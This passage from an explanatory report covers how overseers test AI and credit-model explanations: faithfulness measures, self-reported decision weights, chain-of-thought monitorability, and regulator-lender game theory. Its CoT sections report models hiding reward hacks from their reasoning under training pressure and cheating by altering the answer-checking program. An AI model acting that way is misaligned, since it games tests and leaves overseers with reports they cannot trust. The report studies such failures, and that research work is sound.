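The researchers also compared Qwen's short explanations with its chains of thought. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains 722, but the explanations were consistently more useful for prediction. In Young's tests, however, the chain of thought was much more likely than the final answer to reveal a planted hint. An overseer may predict routine decisions better from the short explanation, but should also read the chain of thought when looking for an improper influence.

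### What nearby cases leave untested

The test can't detect a factor that doesn't vary between the two cases. Suppose a language model decides loan applications exactly as the two-input lender does, with a cut-off of 0.75, and explains that it decides based on past defaults. This explanation predicts every decision among applicants without a credit line, so a test limited to them could give a normalised gain of 1. But the model would still refuse every applicant with a credit line, including those with clean records, and the explanation wouldn't reveal this.

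An explanation that names the wrong factor can also go undetected. Mayne and colleagues used real cases, in which correlated features often change together. If a model relies on occupation but its explanation cites education, the explanation may still correctly predict the decision for someone who differs in both.

The normalised gain is an average, so it can miss rare behaviour, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The models in these experiments also had no evident reason to misreport how they decided. It is still unclear whether the results would hold for a model that tried to conceal its reasons, or how to apply the measure to free-form text.

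### Models that state their decision weights

Overseers of scoring models often want numbers, such as how much a past default counts compared with income. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can give such numbers for their own choices. This is hard to test because a model could guess. Most people prefer larger flats, so a model that reports a preference for size may be repeating common knowledge.

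The researchers therefore gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and assigned each one random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained each model on 50 of each character's choices without showing it the weights.

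Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make new choices and fitted a formula to them to find the weights the model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice, so it couldn't work out the weights by looking back at its decisions.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and actual weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
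| Same, for a model without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The low figures in the middle row rule out common sense as the main explanation. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. At a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and at 0.74 they account for about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

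The training also helped with choices the researchers had not shaped, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Without random weights, this test cannot rule out guessing, because a model may draw on the same general knowledge about Jean Valjean when it chooses and when it reports how it chose.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. Learning the preferences may have taught the models, as a side effect, to report the right weights without inspecting their own workings. For an overseer, why the reports are accurate matters less than how widely they are accurate, and the experiments cover only choices between two options with five attributes.

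The "actual" weights are also a kind of surrogate, since they come from fitting a formula with one weight per attribute. The formula suited the invented characters, whose preferences had that form, but in a model's untrained preferences it would miss interactions like the one between past defaults and credit lines.

### Training models to name what influenced them

Plunkett and colleagues could train on correct reports because they had chosen the weights themselves. For most decisions, nobody has a correct explanation to train on. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by testing one possible influence at a time. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a word or phrase inserted, and check whether the answer changes.

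In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert "secretly" before "stayed late". If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, the inserted word caused the change and a faithful explanation should mention it, but if the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

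The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, gives the model a reward of 1 when it mentions an influential insertion or omits an irrelevant one, and 0 otherwise. A model that mentioned every insertion would therefore be rewarded only when the insertion happened to be influential. Cheah and colleagues score the result by the correlation, across a whole dataset, between whether an insertion influenced the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. The correlation is 1 when the model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answers, and 0 when it mentions all or none.

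Before training, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, scored close to zero. Training raised the score to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.691 on a new set of questions. If half of all insertions matter and the model mentions half of all insertions, a score of 0.664 means that in about 83% of cases the model either mentions an insertion that matters or leaves out one that doesn't. Cheah and colleagues also looked for cheating, such as copying long passages of the prompt to include the right word, and found no sign of it.

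The researchers also tried a simpler kind of training, in which they taught the models to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the same models still struggled to name the influence when they had to explain their decisions. A model that can answer a direct question about a factor may leave it out of a general explanation, so an overseer with a specific worry should ask about it directly.

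Training models to disclose one type of influence did not reliably make them disclose another. Some insertions were neutral words, and others were phrases suggesting the user's opinion. Llama models trained on neutral words became somewhat better at mentioning the user's opinion, but training on opinion phrases did not help them mention neutral words. For Qwen models, training on either type did not help with the other. Cheah and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. A provider that trains a model to disclose one kind of influence therefore has little basis for assuming the model will disclose others.

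*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers prepared the explanations in advance. They identified the word that most influenced each of a model's predictions, wrote an explanation naming that word, and trained the model on these explanations. Cheah and colleagues object that influences vary between models and can shift during training, so explanations prepared once may become outdated.

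### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

Both of these methods reward a model for matching its explanation to its behaviour. A developer can also reward or penalise an explanation's content without checking it against behaviour, but this can make the explanation less informative.

Models don't usually need such pressure to write useful reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate chains of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. Emmons and colleagues warn that changes in training could lower these scores, and that their measure doesn't replace tests of models that deliberately evade monitoring. A chain of thought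 that makes a complete argument for an answer suggested by a hint could presumably score well on both legibility and coverage without mentioning the hint.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a model's written reasoning became less informative. To estimate how training affects a chain of thought, Google analysed an existing run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

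During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features suggesting hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but it is only one small run, and other models may respond differently.

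Google could detect the problem because it compared the reasoning with the solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen far fewer references to hacking and might have concluded that the model had improved. An overseer could be misled in the same way if a provider trained a loan model to stop mentioning postcodes. To check whether postcodes still affect the model's decisions, the overseer would need to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

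Hiding a model's reasoning from the training process may not be enough to protect it from training pressure. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports that pressure on a model's visible output can also affect its chain of thought. In the experiment, a model could pass a task only by cheating, either by altering the program that checked the answer or by reading the answer from it. Training then penalised the model for mentioning this in its output. The grader never saw the chain of thought, but the same model writes both texts, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other.

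Providers sometimes fail to hide a model's reasoning from the training signal. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. The exposure doesn't establish that the model's reasoning became less faithful, but an overseer who plans to rely on a model's written reasoning should ask the provider what its graders could see during training and how it verified this.

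## Choosing which drivers the overseer should see

Most of the tools described so far report the drivers with the largest effects. A small surrogate keeps the inputs that account for most of the variation in a model's scores, and a list of attributions starts with the largest. But an overseer may need to see different drivers. A regulator who worries about recessions learns little from hearing that past defaults matter most to a credit score if she and the lender already agree on how much they should count.

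Blattner and colleagues study this choice in *Unpacking the Black Box*, released in 2021 and heavily revised by May 2024. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer who can understand only a short explanation and a provider who can build any model.

### The rules of the game

The game in the 2024 version has three steps.

1. The overseer decides which inputs the explanation will cover, for example five of the 500 in a credit file.
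2. She sets the coefficients that the explanation must show for those inputs.
3. The provider picks any model, however complex, whose explanation shows those coefficients.

The explanation is a linear regression of the model's outputs on the chosen inputs and a constant. It is a global surrogate, except that the overseer selects the inputs and fixes the regression's result in advance. The provider and the overseer each have a target score for every applicant, and each wants to minimize the average squared distance between the model's scores and that target. The provider's target is the most accurate prediction. The overseer's may differ, for instance if she wants lower scores for borrowers who would default in a recession.

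A great many models share the same regression coefficients, and the provider is free to choose among them. Blattner and colleagues prove that it will choose

score = part set by the overseer + remainder of the provider's preferred model

The remainder is what a regression on the explained inputs leaves over from the model that the provider would have built without any rules. To see why the provider leaves it alone, let y be the outcome (1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not) and s the regression of y on the explained inputs. Regression remainders are uncorrelated with the inputs in the regression, so the provider's prediction error splits into two separate averages:

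error = E[(explained part − s)²] + E[(remainder − (y − s))²]

The overseer's coefficients completely determine the first average. The provider can affect only the second, and the remainder that minimises it is the same whatever coefficients she sets. The provider therefore follows her instructions on the explained inputs and treats everything else as it would have anyway.

This gives the overseer full control over a small part of the model and none over the rest. Suppose a hiring manager's model scores applicants by whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps. If the company regulates only the effect of the degree, the model can still penalise gaps as heavily as before. Women may then still score lower on average if gaps are more common among them.

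### When an explained complex model beats a simple one

The overseer could instead allow only a simple model, here a linear formula with a few inputs. She can read the whole formula and dictate every coefficient, so none of it reflects the provider's aims. Her loss comes from the parts of her preferred score that the formula can't express, whereas with a complex model and an explanation, it comes from the part of her disagreement with the provider that the explanation fails to capture.

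The paper's Theorem 1 compares the two losses. Write f_A for the provider's target, f_P for the overseer's, x_S for the inputs in the explanation and x_T for the inputs in the simple model. The overseer does better with the explained complex model if and only if

min over b of E[(f_A − f_P − b·x_S)²] < min over b of E[(f_P − b·x_T)²]

The left side measures how much of the gap between the two targets a regression leaves unexplained, and the right side measures the same for the overseer's target. Complex models do better when the gap is easier to explain than her target.

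Blattner and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation. A good credit score may combine hundreds of inputs, while lender and regulator may disagree about only a handful. The condition fails when the disagreement is large and as intricate as the model itself, or when the overseer wants something simple. Rudin's argument for readable models can be expressed with the same inequality. If readable models predict nearly as well as complex ones, as she believes they usually do on structured data, the right side is close to zero for an overseer who mainly wants accuracy. The theorem doesn't settle that dispute, because the size of each side has to be found empirically.

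Simple models may also be less fair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that within a general framework for simplifying prediction rules, simplicity and equity conflict, and that simplifying turns a group's disadvantage into bias against it. This is a reason to check even a readable model for disparities. A simple model can still treat groups more equally than a complex one, and in one case in the credit data below, the simple model had the smaller gap.

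### Explaining the disagreement

If the overseer allows a complex model, she still has to choose the inputs for its explanation. An average-behaviour explanation uses the inputs that best predict the model's output. She should instead use a targeted explanation (Theorem 2), which uses the inputs that best predict f_A − f_P, the difference between what the provider wants and what she wants. Both are regressions on a few inputs, so they are equally short and easy to read.

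For a regulator concerned about gaps between groups, the targeted explanation takes a convenient form. Suppose she accepts the lender's measure of accuracy but subtracts a penalty of λ times the difference between the majority's average score and the minority's. Blattner and colleagues show that this is the same as having the target

f_P = f_A − λ / (2m(1 − m)) · (m(x) − m)

Here m is the majority's share of applicants, and m(x) is the probability that someone with credit file x belongs to the majority. If the majority makes up 80% of applicants and λ = 0.02, she would add 0.05 to an applicant's score if their file shows for certain that they belong to the minority, and subtract 0.0125 if it shows for certain that they belong to the majority.

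The two targets therefore differ only in how the score varies with m(x). The best explanation consists of the inputs that best predict group membership, even if they are poor predictors of default. If the data record group membership itself, the overseer needs only the average score of each group, and she can leave the rest of the model alone. The more general result matters in lending because US lenders usually can't use race in a score, and a regulator may have only correlated inputs to work with. (US rules on disparate impact, the legal term for such gaps, changed in 2026, as a later section describes.)

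Lenders already need to know both what drives a model's predictions for particular groups, such as minorities, and what drives its overall behaviour. FinRegLab, a research organisation that worked with Blattner and Spiess on a study of commercial explanation tools, lists these separately and adds a third kind of information, what drives the prediction for one applicant.

### When the two sides only serve different populations

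The theorems above concern parties who want different scores for the same applicant. Sometimes the parties agree about every individual but care about different populations. A company might develop a medical screening tool using its own sample of patients, while the hospital that buys the tool cares about the patients it treats. The company and the hospital agree on the risk of disease for a patient with given symptoms and history.

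Blattner and colleagues show that no restriction or explanation can improve the outcome here. The best unrestricted model gives each type of patient the right risk, so it is best for both populations, whatever their mix of types, as long as every type of patient at the hospital also appears in the company's population.

A limit on complexity can make two parties with different populations of applicants disagree about a simple model when both would have accepted the same complex one. The lender's model from earlier sections gives each of its four types of applicant a different score, and those scores remain right if the mix changes. A linear formula without the interaction can't match all four scores, so the best fit depends on the mix. As the section on surrogates showed, the best formula can count a credit line against applicants in one population and in their favour in another.

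The result doesn't account for limited data. A provider with few examples of some type of patient can't estimate that group's risk accurately, and a flexible model fitted mainly to other patients may predict their risk poorly. A hospital with an unusual population should still test the tool on its own patients.

### Regulating the two-input lender

The lender's model is small enough to work out every policy by hand. As before, x1 = 1 for the half of applicants without a past default and x2 = 1 for the 30% with a credit line. Suppose the regulator believes credit lines are a bad sign in a recession and wants the score lowered by 0.2·(x2 − 0.3). This subtracts 0.14 from the score of each applicant with a credit line and adds 0.06 to everyone else's, so the average score remains 0.65.

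| Applicant | Share | Lender's score | Regulator's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past default, no credit line | 35% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Past default, credit line | 15% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| No past default, no credit line | 35% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| No past default, credit line | 15% | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Without any rules, her loss is 0.7 × 0.06² + 0.3 × 0.14² = 0.0084.

If the lender may use only a simple model on past defaults (x1), the best the regulator can do is 0.53 for applicants with a past default and 0.77 for the others. This model ignores credit lines, and the regulator's loss rises to 0.0105. Banning the use of credit lines would have the same effect, so the regulator would be worse off if she banned the input that worries her. *Explanations with a Purpose* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2023) describes such bans as often inefficient and sometimes counterproductive.

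An average-behaviour explanation of the lender's complex model would select past defaults (x1), because credit lines alone explain none of the variation in the model's scores. The regulator can then require average scores of 0.53 and 0.77 for the two groups. But the lender's model already has those averages, so it passes unchanged, and the regulator's loss is 0.0084, no better than with no constraint.

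**A complex model explained by x2.** The lender's average score is 0.65 with or without a credit line. The regulator requires 0.51 for applicants with one and 0.71 for those without. The lender sacrifices the least accuracy by subtracting 0.14 from the score of every applicant with a credit line and adding 0.06 to the score of every applicant without. This gives exactly the scores in the last column of the table, so the regulator's loss is 0, even though x2 accounts for none of the variation in the lender's original scores.

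Now suppose the regulator wants credit lines to make no difference. Her target is 0.53 for anyone with a past default and 0.77 for anyone without, so she wants to remove only the interaction between the two inputs. A simple model on x1 matches this target exactly. But an explanation based on x1 or x2 alone doesn't capture the interaction, which averages out in both regressions, so the lender keeps its model.

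| Policy | Loss if she wants lower scores for credit lines | Loss if she wants credit lines ignored |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.0084 | 0.0021 |
| Simple model on past defaults | 0.0105 | 0 |
| Complex model explained by past defaults | 0.0084 | 0.0021 |
| Complex model explained by credit lines | 0 | 0.0021 |

The regulator could deal with the interaction by adding it to the explanation as an extra input, but she would first have to suspect that the lender treats credit lines differently depending on past defaults.

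The wrong explanation causes a larger loss when the lender and regulator disagree more. Suppose the lender's own model rewarded credit lines by an extra 0.1 on average, and the regulator's target stayed the same as in the first case. Her loss would still be zero with an explanation based on credit lines, but it would be 0.0189 with one based on past defaults, well above the 0.0105 of the simple model.

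These losses are the regulator's, and the lender may rank the policies differently. In the first case, the lender loses 0.0084 under the credit-line explanation and 0.0021 under the simple model, measured against its own preferred scores. Theorem 1 concerns only what is best for the overseer.

### A test for disparities in credit scores

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender predicts who will repay over the next two years from 518 inputs, using XGBoost, a tree-based method. The explanation covers five inputs. The researchers used names and addresses to estimate whether each person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. About 20% did by this estimate, which was not used in the score. The researchers fitted the models on 80% of the files and evaluated them on the rest.

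The first regulator wants accurate scores but penalises the gap between the two groups' average scores. The lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%, and the approval gap in the table below is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's. The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would give an error of about 0.130.

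| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.101 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, average-behaviour explanation | 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.035 | 0.1142 |

The two explanations shared two of their five inputs. The other three in the average-behaviour explanation were signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts that had ever been delinquent. Those in the targeted explanation were measures of credit use and access, such as the average credit card limit. In the lender's preferred model, the regression coefficient of that limit on predicted default was −0.040, so people with higher limits looked safer. The regulator required a coefficient of +0.008. Minority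 borrowers tend to have lower limits, so this change removes an advantage that mostly went to the majority.

The regulator in the model minimises prediction error plus a penalty on the gap in average scores. The approval gap, which provides the strongest case for targeting, isn't part of her objective, and her simple model leaves a slightly smaller gap in average scores than the targeted explanation does. The published figures imply that she gives this gap a weight of about 0.31. Her total loss is then 0.115 with the targeted explanation, 0.117 with the average-behaviour one, and 0.125 with either her simple model or no constraint at all. Explained complex models therefore do clearly better, as the theorem predicts. Most of her gain comes from having some explanation constraint, and targeting adds a little more.

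The targeted model's approval gap is close to zero partly because the model falls short of what the regulator wants. The complex model she would build for herself has a gap of −2.3 points, meaning it approves minority applicants more often. The near-zero gap also depends on the 85% cut-off.

The simple model is weak on accuracy, but it reduces the approval gap to 1.0 percentage points, according to the paper's table of results. The introduction understates this reduction when it says that the model cuts the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points".

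The simple model is weak because it may use so few inputs. A linear model with all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959, close to XGBoost's 0.0934. Nobody could take in 518 coefficients, so the full linear model isn't a readable alternative, but its accuracy shows that interactions and curves add little in these data. The results were similar when both the simple model and the explanation had ten or twenty inputs. The test did not include the readable models Rudin favours, such as short rule lists or additive models with a curve for each input, and one of those might narrow the difference.

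The lender also loses more accuracy than the paper's "a small cost in predictive power" suggests. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the unconstrained model reduces the error by 0.036, and the targeted constraint removes about a quarter of that reduction. The resulting error of 0.1031 is the same as that of a logistic regression whose only input is a commercial credit score.

An earlier version of the experiment shows that an overseer may have to choose between accuracy and equality. In slides from November 2021, Blattner and colleagues used 50,000 files to compare a neural network with 50 inputs and a logistic regression with 20. They measured disparity as the difference between the groups' average log odds of default. It was 0.935 for the unconstrained network, 0.535 with an average-behaviour explanation and 0.457 with a targeted one. The regulator's preferred logistic regression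 predicted less well but had the smallest disparity, 0.331, so a regulator who cared enough about disparity would have chosen this simpler model.

### A test for downturns

The second regulator cares only about how well the score predicts repayment in a bad economy. The lender gives the bad economy a weight of 20% and normal times 80%. To represent people who are sensitive to the economy, Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 files of people who had recently been refused a credit card. They assumed that all of them would default in a downturn and none would in normal times, so the test uses a stylised downturn rather than data from a recession.

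The last column combines the two errors with the lender's weights.

| Model | Error in normal times | Error in a downturn | Lender's weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.110 |
| Complex, average-behaviour explanation | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.130 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.131 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.123 |
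| Simple, regulator's choice | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.142 |

The regulator needs a constraint here, because the unconstrained complex model is worse for her than her own simple one, but her choice of explanation hardly matters. The average-behaviour explanation lowers the downturn error from 0.1778 to 0.1564, and the targeted one lowers it only slightly further, to 0.1555. The paper's explanation is that both sets of inputs capture a history of credit risk. The people a lender considers risky in normal times are largely the people who would default in a downturn, so a good summary of the score already covers most of the disagreement. Targeting helps more when the disagreement is about something largely unrelated to the main drivers, such as credit lines in the two-input example.

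Blattner and colleagues say that in both tests the regulator and the lender are better off with an explained complex model than with a simple one. For the downturn test, they add that both parties prefer the explained complex model to the simple model chosen under any weighting of their preferences. The table doesn't appear to support this for the lender, whose own simple model has a lower weighted error (0.123) than the targeted model (0.131).

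The claim holds against the simple model that the regulator would choose, which gives the lender 0.142. This is the comparison in Theorem 1, where the regulator sets the simple model's coefficients. In practice, a rule might only limit a score to five inputs and let the lender choose their weights. A lender in this position would prefer such a rule to a targeted explanation, and the regulator would get the worst downturn error in the table. But in the disparity test, the lender predicts better with the targeted model than with either simple one, so both sides gain.

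### What the overseer has to know

To use this method, a regulator would need to know what the data look like, where her aims and the lender's diverge, and whether the reported regression is correct. The main model assumes she knows all three.

The first assumption is easy to overlook in the credit test. To find which coefficients the regulator should demand, the researchers trained her ideal XGBoost model on the same files as the lender's and ran the regression on its scores. A regulator who can do this has already built the model she wants. The researchers note that the theory still applies to an overseer who knows the data but can't inspect the lender's model, perhaps because it is proprietary. But few agencies have both a lender's data and the staff to train their own model on it.

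For the two-input lender, if the regulator demands a coefficient on credit lines that differs from the ideal by e, her loss is 0.21·e², where 0.21 is the variance of x2. The ideal is −0.2 and the lender's own coefficient is zero, so having no rule is equivalent to an error of 0.2. A rule therefore helps only if its coefficient is less than 0.2 from the ideal, and demanding −0.4 would be no better than having no rule.

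Blattner and colleagues reply that an overseer who is unsure about the data can still choose inputs by averaging over her beliefs. For each state of the world she considers possible, she works out how much of the disagreement each set of inputs would leave unexplained, and she picks the set with the lowest average. In their 2023 slides, they compare simple and complex models in the same way. Averaging answers the objection for the choice of inputs, but the overseer also has to set the coefficients.

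The 2021 version of the paper gives uncertainty a larger role. In it, Blattner and colleagues assume that the overseer writes the rules before she knows what the data will show or which providers have different aims from hers. Fixing part of the model in advance prevents a misaligned provider from distorting that part, but also prevents any provider from adapting it to new data. Suppose the right coefficient on credit lines could vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the lender would always set it 0.1 too high. The average loss would be 0.21 × 0.15² = 0.0047 if she fixed the coefficient at her best guess, and 0.21 × 0.1² = 0.0021 if she left it to the lender. She should fix the coefficient only if the lender's bias is larger than her own uncertainty about the right value.

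The overseer can postpone learning what the provider's training data show, but even in that version she has to learn it before she carries out the audit.

The 2021 version also shows that an explanation with k numbers can remove a disagreement completely if the disagreement has at most k dimensions and the overseer knows what they are. Suppose a lender wants to raise everyone's score, and to raise the scores of heavy credit users further. It differs from the regulator in two ways, so an explanation with a constant and one slope is enough to stop it. If the lender also wants to favour heavy users who have never defaulted, that adds a third difference, and two numbers are no longer enough.

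A provider can shift its distortion to drivers the overseer doesn't see. In an example from the same paper, the regulator checks the overall average score and the effect of past defaults. The lender can then raise the scores of heavy credit users and lower everyone else's just enough to keep the average unchanged, and the regulator sees the same explanation an honest lender would give.

An overseer who doesn't know where the aims diverge could start with the model's mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest that regulators compare error rates across groups and across types of error. If a model wrongly refuses good applicants far more often than it wrongly accepts bad ones, or does so mainly for one group, the provider may be putting its own interests ahead of the public's. They would then presume that the provider should disclose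 more, unless it can justify the pattern. They argue that asking for error rates does little harm, because the rates reveal neither trade secrets nor ways for applicants to cheat.

A regulator could use error patterns to decide which disagreement to target, but in lending these patterns are incomplete. A lender sees whether approved applicants repay but usually doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg also treat disparities as a reason to investigate, not as proof of illegal discrimination.

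Finally, the overseer must be able to trust the regression. The theoretical model assumes that she sees the correct coefficients. In practice, someone must run the provider's actual model on a suitable set of applicants to get them. The mix of applicants can reverse the sign of the credit line's slope, so a lender that chose the sample could also choose whether credit lines appear to help or hurt. The next section discusses whether outsiders can check such reports.

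### Judging the results instead

An overseer could ignore the model's workings and penalise bad results, such as high default rates or unequal approvals. This would require no explanation and no knowledge of the inputs. Blattner and colleagues object that results often arrive only after the lender has made the loans. Results also reflect luck as well as the lender's choices, since defaults may be high because the lender took excessive risks or because a recession hit a careful one. A lender that fears punishment for bad luck may refuse all risky applicants, including many who would repay.

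The 2021 version makes this a formal result. It assumes that failing an audit is ruinous and that any default rate is possible with any model, even if some rates are much more likely with some models than with others. If the regulator failed lenders for high default rates, no model could guarantee a pass, so even lenders that shared her aims would rather leave the market. Blattner and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the ruinous penalty. If fines rose gradually with the harm, like a tax on pollution, outcomes such as default rates could be useful in an audit.

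The argument therefore supports using explanations alongside results. The 2024 version concludes that the best policy would combine restrictions on explanations before a model is used with fines for bad outcomes afterwards. It also accepts that good data on outcomes would further weaken the case for limiting complexity. An explanation helps most when results are slow or noisy, as with a risk that appears only in a recession. A lender can measure a gap in approvals within weeks, so the results may be enough to detect the problem, and the explanation can help find its source.

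The size of the penalty matters for explanations too. The provider in the game always complies, but a real firm may compare the cost of complying with the cost of getting caught. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) describes this decision for a company that uses an algorithm to target its marketing. A readable policy reduces the company's short-term profit but also lowers its expected penalties under laws that give people a right to an explanation. If those penalties are small or rare, the company may make more money by keeping a black-box policy.

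The game also has only one provider and no customers who can go elsewhere. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two competing firms that explain their AI's decisions to consumers. They find that a rule requiring full explanations can be redundant and can leave both firms and consumers worse off. These explanations go to consumers, not to a regulator, so the result doesn't contradict Theorem 1. But it means a regulator who asks for a targeted explanation should not assume that publishing a fuller one would be even better.

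### Choosing facts case by case

The explanations in the game cover a whole population, and every applicant's score goes into the same regression. A similar problem arises when an overseer reviews individual decisions. A loan officer or hiring manager can look at only a few facts about each applicant, so someone has to decide which facts those are.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that sees the full file and shows a person up to k facts from it. The person fills in the rest from general knowledge and makes the decision. The algorithm can show the same facts every time or choose them for each case. Choosing them for each case usually works much better, because the algorithm can point out what is surprising. For example, if nearly every applicant has a steady job, the person will assume that this one does, so the algorithm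 needs to mention employment only when that assumption is wrong.

The best choice of facts depends on how the reader interprets them. A naive reader takes the facts at face value, while a sophisticated one also considers why the algorithm selected them and draws inferences from what it left out. Finding the best policy for choosing facts for sophisticated readers is computationally intractable in general, and that policy can fail badly with naive readers. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers. For them, it often works well to add one fact at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the reader's understanding.

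They simulated this with about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, each with 44 characteristics. With up to ten facts per home, choosing the facts separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with using a fixed list. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than the price. Extra facts can hurt because a reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a true one, and the algorithm leaves such facts out. The simulated readers were mathematical models, so the results don't show how much real loan officers would gain.

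The approach also assumes that the algorithm's designer wants the same decision as the reader. Every highlighted fact is true, but a designer with other aims could mislead the reader by leaving out the fact that matters most. For example, a lender that selected the facts for a regulator's case reviews could do this in every file.

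## What an explanation rules out and whether outsiders can check it

A regulator who can't see a lender's model may use an explanation of one decision to infer how the model treats other applicants. How much she can infer depends on which other models would have produced the same explanation. In the two-input example, the applicant with no past default and a credit line scores 0.7. Relative to the average score of 0.65, the Shapley values are +0.085 for having no past default and −0.035 for the credit line. A very different model has the same average score and gives this applicant the same score and Shapley values.

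| Applicant | Lender's model | Another model with the same explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Past default, no credit line | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Past default, credit line | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| No past default, no credit line | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| No past default, credit line | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Closing the credit line would raise the applicant's score to 0.8 under the lender's model but lower it to 0.55 under the other model. The explanation is correct for both models, so the applicant can't use it to work out which result to expect.

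The explanation still rules out a lot. Before the regulator received it, she knew one of the four scores, and the other three could have been anything from 0 to 1. The explanation gives her two equations for those three scores, so she needs only one more score to calculate the other two.

### Models that fit the prediction and the explanation

Günther and colleagues, in a paper first posted in August 2025 and revised in November 2026, turn this kind of comparison into a general definition. They start with a set F of models that the overseer considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most five levels. The real model f gives a score to a case x₀ and an explanation of that score. This leaves two smaller sets:

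F_predict = all models in F that give x₀ the same score as f

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct

Almost any explanation excludes at least one model, so an explanation isn't informative just because F_explain is smaller than F_predict. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of other cases and compare the outputs that each set of models could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with nonzero probability, the models in F_predict can produce some combination of outputs that the models in F_explain can't.

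The slope of a decision tree fails this test. A tree's output is a series of flat steps, so its slope is zero for almost every applicant. A zero slope rules out only trees that split exactly at the applicant's own values, and moving such a split very slightly gives a tree with the same outputs on the sample. An explanation that only repeats the score also fails, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

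The test is a minimal requirement. An explanation passes even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around x₀, and the definition doesn't cover how to use the information. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### Two curves through one point

Gradient explanations, which report how fast the score changes as each input changes, show why an explanation can be correct and still uninformative. Imagine a graph of an applicant's score against income, where u is income in thousands of pounds above £30,000. One model is a straight line and the other is a curve:

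line = 0.6 + 0.01u

curve = 0.6 + 0.01u − 0.002u²

At £30,000, the line and the curve both have a score of 0.6 and a slope of 0.01 per £1,000, but they differ everywhere else. At £40,000, the line gives 0.7 and the curve gives 0.5. An applicant who earns £30,000 and knows only their score and the slope can't tell whether a £10,000 raise would increase or decrease that score.

The proof by Günther and colleagues extends this to any finite sample. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 other incomes at random. There is a gap around £30,000 that contains none of them. Within that gap, we can smoothly bend any smooth curve that passes through 0.6 at £30,000 so that it has the required slope there, whatever its scores at the sampled incomes. The new curve fits the explanation and leaves all 1,000 scores unchanged, so the slope rules out no combination of scores on the sample.

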